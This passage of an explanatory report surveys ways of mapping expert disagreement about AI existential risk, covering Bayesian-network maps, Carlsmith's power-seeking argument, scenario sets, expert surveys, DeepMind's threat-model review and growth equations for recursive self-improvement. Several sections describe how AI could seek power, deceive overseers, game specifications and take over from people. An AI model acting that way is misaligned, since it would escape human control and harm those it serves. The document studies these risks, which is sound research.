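If a sceptic thinks HLMI has only a 10 per cent chance of being an agent but accepts everything else, the chance of a fast takeoff falls from 28 to 20 per cent. Another sceptic, who accepts the 60 per cent figure but puts feasibility at 10 per cent, gets 12 per cent. On these numbers, evidence about feasibility would do more to settle the argument than evidence about agency, a difference the sceptics would not have found by comparing overall forecasts.

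The fragment needs eight probabilities, four of them for the last question, which has two *parents* (nodes with arrows pointing to it). If the mapmaker adds a third parent, such as whether there is plenty of spare computing hardware, the last question alone needs eight. Each further parent doubles that number, so five parents require 32 probabilities and eight require 256. Many of these concern combinations of answers that no expert has thought about.

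Mapmakers can reduce the number of probabilities needed by assuming a rule. If they assume that takeoff is fast only when HLMI tries to improve itself *and* succeeds, they don't need separate probabilities for whether takeoff is fast. MTAIR's map uses some AND, OR and NOT nodes to apply such rules. But everyone who uses the map must then accept the rule, including people who think takeoff could be fast for some other reason. Another option is a conditional tree, in which forecasters answer a few chosen questions in sequence, though it captures fewer of the connections between questions.

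### How far the second stage got

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a progress report on the second stage of MTAIR, notes that asking experts for the date of HLMI is unhelpful if they have different ideas of what HLMI means or doubt that the concept is valid. Before collecting numbers, the team therefore began with *pile sorting*, a method from anthropology. A participant gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, adds any that are missing, and explains the choices to an interviewer.

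At the time of that account, the team had tried their methods only on one another, not on outside experts. They also had no good way to summarise the results other than describing each conversation at length.

Choosing the experts was difficult too. People who worry about mesa-optimisation disagree about what it is, and people who don't worry about it may not understand the question well enough to answer. Surveying only people who can answer would therefore bias the results towards concern. The leading researchers have little time, and the team suspected that generalist forecasters might give better probabilities than specialists. They had not decided how to represent an expert's confidence in an estimate. One option was Dempster–Shafer theory, the source of the belief and plausibility measures that Lohn later applied to AI risk. The team acknowledged that the map might be more valuable than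 any numerical estimates.

### Carlsmith's argument in numbers

By 2023 the project had produced a working numerical model, but of a single argument. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, used Analytica to model an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their strategic situation. In the version that Martin and colleagues used, a catastrophe requires six steps:

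1. Developers become able to build such systems by a given date, such as 2070.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still seem useful.
4. Developers deploy power-seeking systems anyway, and these cause a global catastrophe.
5. People fail to stop the systems from taking over.
6. The takeover destroys or severely limits humanity's potential.

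Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having happened, so the risk is the product of all six. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent. A chain like this needs only one number per step, which avoids the doubling in the last example, but it leaves out any other route to catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked other AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's six-step argument and give their own probabilities. In the model, these gave a median risk of about 9 per cent, with large differences between reviewers. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the six steps, and no choice of numbers could express their disagreement with the structure.

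The structure can also determine whether doubt about the inputs raises or lowers the median risk. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that a catastrophe requires two independent events, each with a 50 per cent chance. The risk is 25 per cent. If the forecaster doubts these figures and thinks each chance could equally well be 10 or 90 per cent, the risk could be 1, 9, 9 or 81 per cent. The mean is still 25 per cent, but the median falls to 9. If *safety* requires two events with the same probabilities, the mean risk stays at 75 per cent, but the median rises to 91.

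Martin and colleagues saw the first effect in their own model. When they increased the uncertainty around Carlsmith's numbers, the median risk fell from 5 to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean hardly changed. They conclude that anyone who decides by expected outcomes should use the mean and treat the fall in the median as an illusion.

People disagree about which framing to use. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks many things must go right, because any of several developers could cause a disaster. Others reply that people have never needed a complete plan to get through earlier dangers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that people who discussed the model with the team thought that Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but also that simply switching to the pessimistic structure would be no better.

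The 2023 model didn't merge these views. Martin and colleagues wrote that combining ideas from different arguments was "really tough" because the arguments often rest on incompatible concepts. They kept Carlsmith's steps separate from broader considerations, such as comparisons with earlier technologies, and let users choose how much weight to give each. This averages the views, with the problems that averaging brings, and does not give their holders a common causal structure.

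### Getting language models to draw the map

In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) estimates, based partly on the complexity of the models, that mapping by hand took 200 to 400 expert-hours for each argument that MTAIR formalised. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, uses language models to do the work in two passes. The first turns a text into an indented list of causes and effects, and the second adds probabilities. Software then converts the list into a Bayesian network.

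The main test was Carlsmith's argument. Meyer reports that the system turned it into a network in minutes, compared with weeks by hand. This speed doesn't show that the network is right, and Meyer describes extraction as still imperfect and validation as preliminary.

Two examples in the thesis contain errors. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer gives probabilities for six premises attributed to Carlsmith and says that they imply a risk of 5 per cent, but they multiply to 6.4. Meyer's second premise also concerns AI systems pursuing objectives, whereas Carlsmith's concerns incentives to build them. In a sample of the system's notation, people have a 20 per cent chance of losing control of the future. The chance of catastrophe is 95 per cent if they do and 0.1 per cent if they don't. These figures imply a 19 per cent risk, but the sample gives 5 per cent. Neither example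 measures how often the software makes mistakes. A program could catch the arithmetic errors, but noticing that a premise's meaning has changed requires someone who knows the original argument.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) studies many speakers at once, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, in which researchers, executives and others talk at length about AI. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker had left unstated but that the argument needed. The final data set has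 1,943 conclusions.

The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, checked whether one person could hold both conclusions, and looked for the premises that clashed. They labelled a clash a *root* if it did not depend on any other.

One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. The models found seven disagreements between them and traced four back to a fifth, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two roots they listed are whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones and whether society's record of developing countermeasures applies to AI. These two may be a single crux, because both set a claim of LeCun's against Yampolskiy's premise that an existential disaster allows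 no second chance.

The table shows how common the three main types of root clash were in each debate. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if clashes followed the mix of premises in the arguments.

| Debate | Pairs with conflicting conclusions | Causal claims | Forecasts | Current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82% | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) |
| Jobs | 37% | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) |
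| Human relationships | 26% | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) |

Value judgements made up 11 per cent of root clashes about existential risk. They appeared more prominent in the debate about relationships, where people argue over whether an artificial companion can count as a real one. However, that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Koçak and colleagues infer that further evidence could narrow much of the dispute over existential risk, at least for onlookers.

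One objection to the finding of little moral conflict is that podcast guests often leave their values unstated, and the models classified 42 per cent of value premises as implicit. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers such premises and that a months-long collaboration between opponents produced a similar finding. The second reply is stronger, because the premises a model fills in are guesses about what the speaker would accept.

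Disputes over definitions account for only about 4 per cent of root clashes over existential risk, yet the MTAIR team found disputed terms to be their first obstacle. The method may undercount such disputes because it looks for incompatible claims about the same proposition. If two guests mean different things by "AGI", the models could record a disagreement about when it will arrive and miss the one about what it means.

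Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments against thirty of the summaries. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, after improvements, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found no invented content. But language models had written the summaries, so the students could not catch anything the summaries had left out or distorted. The check also didn't cover the later steps, in which the models pair arguments and classify the clashes, so the percentages in the table have had much less human checking than the arguments. The prompts were tuned to these models and this podcast, and Koçak and colleagues say that anyone using the method elsewhere would need to retune them.

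### Who chooses the nodes

Of the four kinds of agreement, maps help most with agreement on terms, because a mapmaker has to write each claim precisely enough for other people to answer it. They also help somewhat with agreement on causal structure, because opponents can often accept the same question and give different answers. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy could presumably both accept a node about whether AI will improve gradually. None of these projects shows that using a map brought people's probabilities or priorities closer together.

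Maps have done more in other fields. Martin and colleagues describe a long dispute over what to do with disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After a model focused discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations supported the same plan, and the state made it law. This is encouraging, though Chrisman was chief technology officer of the company behind Analytica and so had an interest in the method's success. The parties also had a defined set of platforms and a decision to make, whereas people who disagree about AI have no agreed list of options or outcomes.

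A more basic objection is that the mapmaker's worldview determines which nodes the map includes. The early projects give this some support. Cottier and Shah said in hindsight that they had chosen ideas closely connected to AI systems working against humans, and had included only those they found plausible. A commenter pointed out that the diagram leaves out AI misuse and the question of whether developers will be careful by default. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some others on recursive self-improvement and on one actor coming to dominate the world, so his six steps omit much of what makes *AI 2027* alarming.

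Some omissions are easy to repair. The reply to the commenter accepted that developers' caution was a real crux and that it would be good to expand the map to cover it. The MTAIR team likewise asked readers to point out missing uncertainties. Working from transcripts, as Koçak and colleagues do, also helps because the claims come from the speakers, but it doesn't remove the mapmaker's influence. The podcast's host chose the guests, and the researchers used their own judgement to group the causal stories under thirteen underlying questions.

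Adding nodes helps less when someone rejects the map's terms. None of MTAIR's main modules covers the institutions and slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, and the map's final outcomes are all catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor could enter low probabilities throughout, but the map would then show that they are sceptical, not why. A fair map would need a route from AI progress through adoption and regulation to ordinary outcomes, and they would have to help draw it.

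Mapmakers can find disagreements about a map's structure by letting people refuse a question, as Cottier and Shah did with "defer". One of Carlsmith's reviewers declined to use his six steps, and the blank result revealed such a disagreement. Filling the blank with the other reviewers' average would have hidden it.

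## Small sets of scenarios, and surveys that put probabilities on them

Few officials who have to plan for AI will work through a map with dozens of nodes, so governments and international bodies usually offer them four or five scenarios instead. Each scenario combines answers to all the important questions, so people who disagree about what will happen can at least discuss the same few futures. But the people who write the scenarios have to discard almost all the possible combinations of answers.

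### From many combinations to a few

The simplest method is a *two-axis grid*. A planner picks two important, uncertain questions, gives each two possible answers, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the advance of AI and trends in workers' skills as its two axes to describe the job market in 2030.

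A grid shows only the disagreements that its axes measure. Suppose one planner combines the pace of AI progress with whether people keep control of AI, and another combines the pace of progress with the speed of adoption. They would sort four familiar views like this:

| View | Progress and control | Progress and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fast, control lost | Fast, quick adoption |
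| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Fast, control kept | Fast, quick adoption |
| AI as normal technology, if capabilities rise quickly | Fast, control kept | Fast, slow adoption |
| Present methods stall | Slow, control kept | Slow, slow adoption |

The first grid puts Narayanan and Kapoor's view in the same box as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, although they reject most of the events that lead to that ending. The second grid separates the two, but it puts both endings of *AI 2027* in one box, even though AI kills almost everyone in one of them. A safety regulator and a ministry of labour might reasonably choose different grids, and each would miss a dispute that matters to the other.

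*Morphological analysis* can handle more uncertainties. The planner lists the main ones, gives each a few possible states, and asks experts which states cannot occur together. Five uncertainties with three states each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but the experts compare only two uncertainties at a time. The five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, so the experts make 90 judgements instead of 243.

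Each pair they rule out removes 27 of the 243 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can take any of their states. The method saves more work as the problem grows. Ten uncertainties with three states each have 59,049 combinations but need only 405 judgements.

Checking states only in pairs can miss contradictions among three of them. Suppose a scenario combines three states: AI can do nearly all office work, firms use it for everything it can do, and office employment stays the same. Any two could be true together, but all three are hard to reconcile unless new office jobs appear that AI cannot do.

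A bigger worry for merging views is that each judgement of consistency is also a claim about causes. An expert who rules out very capable AI together with slow adoption has taken a side in the disagreement about diffusion. None of the remaining combinations then includes the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and this happens without anyone having to argue that it is unlikely.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used a version of this method. Officials wrote it quickly in 2023 to inform that year's AI Safety Summit. They began with five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Thirteen passed the consistency checks. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, so a scenario's selection is not evidence that it is likely.

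The Government Office for Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, shows how changing the axes can restore a disagreement that a set of scenarios had obscured. The earlier set counted effects on jobs under "use", which made it hard to express a dispute between people who expect widely used AI to replace workers and people who expect it to help them. The update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, reach the same broad level of capability, but in one people find new roles and in the other AI displaces a large share of office workers.

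The 2026 set shows less of another disagreement, about how widely very capable AI will be used. In the earlier set, a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 out of 5 for capability and 2 for use. In the 2026 set, adoption is low only in Slow Burn, where capability is also low. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that better AI leads to more adoption, and that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to very capable AI that spreads slowly, so a civil servant who tests a policy against all five scenarios will not have tested it against their view.

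### The OECD's four rates of progress

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, took a simpler approach. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) arranges the OECD's scenarios by a single variable, how fast the most advanced AI systems improve.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
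|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
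| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

This line is based on nine indicators, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. These scores allow almost two million profiles. Hobbs and colleagues describe twelve: the four main scenarios and two variants of each. One variant, "Forgetful AI", represents the view that rapid progress will leave weaknesses in memory and learning. Superintelligence, which arrives within a few years in *AI 2027*, is a speculative variant of the accelerating scenario.

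The team reviewed published research, extrapolated trends, interviewed nine technical experts and had a wider OECD expert group review the drafts. As evidence for acceleration, they note that software developers already use AI widely, including to improve the algorithms behind AI. Against it, they cite a randomised trial in which AI assistants did not make expert programmers more productive on work they knew well, and the possibility that shortages of energy or computing power would hold back AI research even if programming became much faster. People who disagree about takeoff could accept all of this evidence but weigh it differently.

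The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adopts all four scenarios, along with their causes and historical comparisons. It concludes that governments need contingency plans for several of them. This gives the scenarios much more influence than an ordinary working paper would have, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD team interviewed, and the team also thanks the review's writers for their input.

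The three official sets differ most in what they vary and in how little progress they allow:

| Set | What varies | Main evidence | Least progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, written in 2023 | Five uncertainties | More than 70 experts, workshops and published research | Some improvement, slower than many expected |
| OECD, 2026 | Capability only | Research and trends up to October 2025, nine interviews, expert review | A plateau at about the 2025 level |
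| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Six uncertainties | New desk research, expert workshops and peer review | Systems substantially more capable than those of 2026 |

The OECD's set includes a scenario in which present methods stall immediately, which the newer British set lacks. Only the British set has a scenario for people who think the main question is how institutions will respond. The OECD paper mentions that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption, but none of its main scenarios is about that.

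Newer evidence also makes it hard to maintain that AI progress stopped after 2025, as the OECD's first scenario assumes. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the longest tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in 2025 at about 2.5 hours, and says this length had been doubling every seven months. The Government Office for Science cites 12 hours for February 2026, well ahead of that trend. These are mostly tidy programming tasks, so the results don't establish how well AI performs at messier work. Progress could still plateau, but at a higher level than in the OECD's scenario.

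### Why the official sets have no probabilities

None of the three sets assigns probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues say that the uncertainty is too great, although the performance levels their experts expected mostly matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its remit. Its scenarios overlap, and they leave out any response by the British government so that departments can use them to test possible policies. According to the earlier set, it is implausible that a government would do nothing until 2030. Any probability given to one of these scenarios would therefore have to assume that Britain did not act.

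Climate researchers have also argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 emissions scenarios in four families and gave none of them a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then guess the probabilities themselves, and their guesses would probably be worse. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices and that assigning probabilities to such choices would give a false impression of precision.

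Researchers later settled on five *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, arranged on a grid with one axis for how hard it would be to cut emissions and the other for how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate. Four pathways are in the corners and the fifth is in the middle. Teams around the world can run their own models on the same pathways and compare the results. But the new pathways again came without probabilities, and Schneider's worry turned out to be reasonable. Many studies treated RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway, as "business as usual", even after other researchers had come to think it unlikely.

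The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, names the climate pathways as one inspiration for its AI scenarios. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis and expert consultation to develop five scenarios, including a plateau in capabilities. Such a set can give people common terms, as the climate pathways did. But readers are likely to guess at probabilities here too, and if a set has one scenario for each rate of progress, they might treat the rates as equally likely.

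### Surveying researchers about kinds of catastrophe

Instead of leaving readers to guess, surveys can ask experts how likely each scenario is. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and to some independent researchers. Seventy-five replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that they divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" category, on the assumption that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. The five scenarios were:

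1. A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
2. Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people permanently lose control of the future.
3. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and people gradually lose some of their influence.
4. Developments in AI make a war between people much worse.
5. Someone deliberately misuses AI.

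The median answers were between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". Individual researchers had strong opinions, even though such similar medians could suggest a shared view that nobody can tell the scenarios apart. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and nearly two-thirds of respondents gave three or more scenarios 10 per cent or less. The average distance from the mean probability was between 9 and 18 percentage points, compared with about 28 if the group had consisted of six equal camps, each certain of a different answer.

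The medians also mislead when added together, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and their medians add up to less than 40 per cent. But when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each person's answers first, the median total was 50 per cent. Anyone who publishes a median for each scenario should therefore also publish medians for the combinations that readers are likely to care about.

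Respondents were unsure of their answers. On a scale from 0 (a random choice) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die), their median confidence was 2. Sixty-nine per cent had lowered their probability for the scenario of a single hostile AI since entering the field. They may have done so because they had learned of other dangers, not because they found the old argument weaker.

A commenter noticed that the survey's definition of a catastrophe covered cases in which people used AI too little. For example, a nuclear war might count if a well-aligned AI could have prevented it. Another reader objected that too much AI and too little AI call for opposite responses. The team replied that they had intended to include both cases but should have said so in the instructions. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The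 survey is better evidence of disagreement among researchers than of how likely any scenario was.

The popularity of "other" suggested that the list was incomplete. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* later drew on the survey to describe catastrophes that people could cause with AI, without AI systems taking over. A commenter on the survey planned a more systematic approach, combining three or four possible states for each feature of the future. This gave tens of millions of combinations, which the commenter hoped to narrow down by asking people how likely each state was.

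### DeepMind's consensus threat model

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for what different accounts of catastrophe, which they called *threat models*, had in common. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* covers accounts in which misaligned AI leads to existential catastrophe, and sorts them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster.

There were two technical causes. In *specification gaming*, a system learns the goal its designers wrote down, which differs from what they meant, as when a game-playing system exploits a scoring error. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. For example, a system might learn to go to the right-hand side of the screen because the prize was always there in training, and keep doing so after someone moved the prize.

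The group also described two possible paths to disaster, through the interaction of many systems or through a misaligned system that seeks power. It placed Carlsmith's six-step argument among those that combine both technical causes with power-seeking.

The group then looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. They concluded that alignment researchers might agree more than it appears from their arguments, because many threat models, including the group's own, describe similar sources of danger. They still saw disagreement about how hard alignment is and what would count as a solution. Overall, the group found some agreement on causal structure, but much less on probabilities or on which research would help.

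A consensus within one team is weak evidence about a whole field, particularly if its members only have to agree that something is "plausible". One commenter thought a simpler story should be the default. In that story, developers train AI systems on human approval, which already rewards systems for deceiving the people who judge them, so deception doesn't require a system to plan or seek power. The *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* criticizes the DeepMind classification for a different reason, calling it inadequate because some threat models need finer distinctions between technical causes. Its own descriptions of the models are more detailed, which makes them more accurate but harder to compare.

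The two causes have still proved useful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) used them to organise the evidence that AI systems will become misaligned. With a small set of types, people can collect evidence on each cause without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

The scheme leaves out war and misuse, two of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, start from a wider list of four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), then concentrate on technical approaches to the first two. The 2022 consensus therefore concerned only one of these four areas.

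### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, known as LEAP, about AI. One question in the results published in late 2025 described three scenarios for the end of 2030. The scenarios covered what AI could do cheaply and reliably, not how widely people would use it.

In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, plan and book a family holiday, and write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student could. Some modern homes would have a robot that could make coffee. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels, outperform any programmer, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario fell between them.

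The experts' answers averaged 28 per cent for slow progress and 23 per cent for rapid, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate. The institute first presented these figures as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But it had asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

Critics pointed out that a predicted share of the panel isn't the same as a probability. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another is sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". If both report the average share they expect, both will answer 23 per cent, although the second might think cures for cancer by 2030 almost impossible. The first could also sensibly answer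 zero, since that is the most likely share.

One of the survey's authors, speaking personally, defended the design, arguing that the institute can score predictions about the panel's future judgement and so reward accurate forecasters even when the scenarios are open to interpretation. The author still thought the results could be described as the probability that reality would "best match" a scenario. In December 2025 the institute changed its description to match the question, and it now reports the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose each scenario. This correction was right, because the original description would be accurate only if panellists had reported average shares and expected to be unanimous in 2030.

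The other main criticism was that the slow scenario was too fast. A panellist who expected almost no progress had to choose this scenario, which the critic thought described something close to AGI. Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect rapid progress, did not expect household robots comparable to those in the scenario until 2032. The survey's author replied that "best match" was meant to include slower progress than the scenario described, and that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. The author added that some panellists believed the slow scenario had already happened.

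METR's figure for February 2026 gives those panellists some support. A system that can complete half of all 12-hour programming tasks in a test may not be far from doing half of eight-hour freelance jobs, although real jobs are messier. The figure doesn't support the scenario's predictions about robots. Because the scenario combines skills that have advanced at different speeds, two people who choose it may expect quite different futures. The institute did warn panellists about uneven progress and asked them to choose the best overall match. It also asks narrower questions, which are easier to check and better for finding out where people disagree.

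### How wording changes the answer

Framing effects have long been a problem in surveys of AI researchers. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned large numbers of authors at machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could outperform people at every task within 45 years, but the figure was 120 years when the question was about every job. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard the two questions as logically equivalent.

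The gap is too large to ignore, and it persisted in the 2023 survey, which gave the dates of 2047 and 2116 mentioned earlier. The responses could still be defensible, since an occupation might involve more than a list of tasks, and people may take a question about jobs to mean whether employers will actually replace workers.

AI Impacts also tested a smaller change, asking some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, and the date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, a shift about as large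 as the framing effect.

For very unlikely events, the format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered as "1 in X", and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The institute's defender saw this as a special difficulty with low probabilities, not proof that wording distorts every forecast equally. That seems fair, but many probabilities of AI catastrophe are low enough for it to apply.

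Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion by avoiding labels such as AGI. In 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do certain percentages of the tasks that people are paid to do, and 164 completed the survey. They distinguished between a collection of specialised systems and a single broadly capable one.

| Capability | Median years until a 50% chance |
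|---|---|
| Specialised systems do 50% of tasks | 10 |
| Specialised systems do 90% of tasks | 25 |
| One broad system does 90% of tasks | 32.5 |
| Specialised systems do 99% of tasks | 50 |
| One broad system does 99% of tasks | 50 |

These answers show how much "transformative AI" can vary with the threshold, even within one survey. But clearer wording did not remove all the differences. People at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two more general conferences, and the difference was statistically significant for every forecast.

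Anyone comparing surveys therefore needs to check who answered and what they were asked. Asking similar people the same question again is more informative than comparing dates from different questions. So Sarma and colleagues put more trust in the shift towards earlier dates, which appears across several methods and definitions, than in any particular date.

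## Simulation models that turn rival views into settings of one equation

A simulation model calculates a trajectory from rules about how one quantity affects another, such as how much faster research goes with more researchers, whereas a survey can put a probability on each scenario without explaining how it would come about. If people with rival views accept the rules, they can each enter their own numbers and see whether the model reproduces their forecast. If it does so for each of them, their dispute is about those numbers. Most of these models are about AI R&D automation, which the takeoff crux depends on.

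### Four ways automated research could go

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a CSET workshop, found that experts often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. It describes four such pictures.

In an *explosion*, AI does a growing share of AI research. It might raise productivity by 20 per cent at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, because faster progress soon makes it possible to automate the harder tasks. In a *fizzle*, AI also does a growing share of the research, but the research yields too little to keep the improvements compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.

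*Amdahl's law* is a rule from computer science about how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. When the rule is applied to research, AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, while others, such as devising new research programmes, set the overall pace. In an *expanding pie*, people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

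The four cover both ends of the debate. *AI 2027* describes an explosion, and Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

### One equation for explosion and fizzle

Economists have a standard equation for how research builds on itself, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. For example, the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on that measure. If L is the amount of research labour, then

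improvement in A per year = a × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The constant a sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, the return to labour, is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is zero, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero, that percentage falls as the software gets better. Economists have found that steady growth in industries from farming to semiconductors requires more and more researchers, so β is well above zero in those industries.

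Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = a × L^λ × A^(−β). Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Research labour then grows in proportion to A, so A can replace L in the equation:

g = a·A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

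| Return to labour (with β = 1) | Each later doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |

In the first row, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. This matches how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion, as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation has to fail at some point, and it can't show how far an explosion would go. In the last row, growth slows but never stops, which is a milder slowdown than the fizzle that Toner and colleagues describe.

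A true plateau requires the further assumption that training compute (the computing power used in training) limits the gains from raising A. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases. Past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, which is some evidence for a weaker version of this assumption.

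The equation lets people with opposite forecasts state their disagreement as a difference of 0.4 in one number. Early evidence may not help them resolve it, because after two doublings the scenarios in the first and last rows are only about three months apart, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI progress.

### Work that AI can't do

The growth equation assumes that AI can do all of the research. Amdahl's formula drops that assumption. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

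1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

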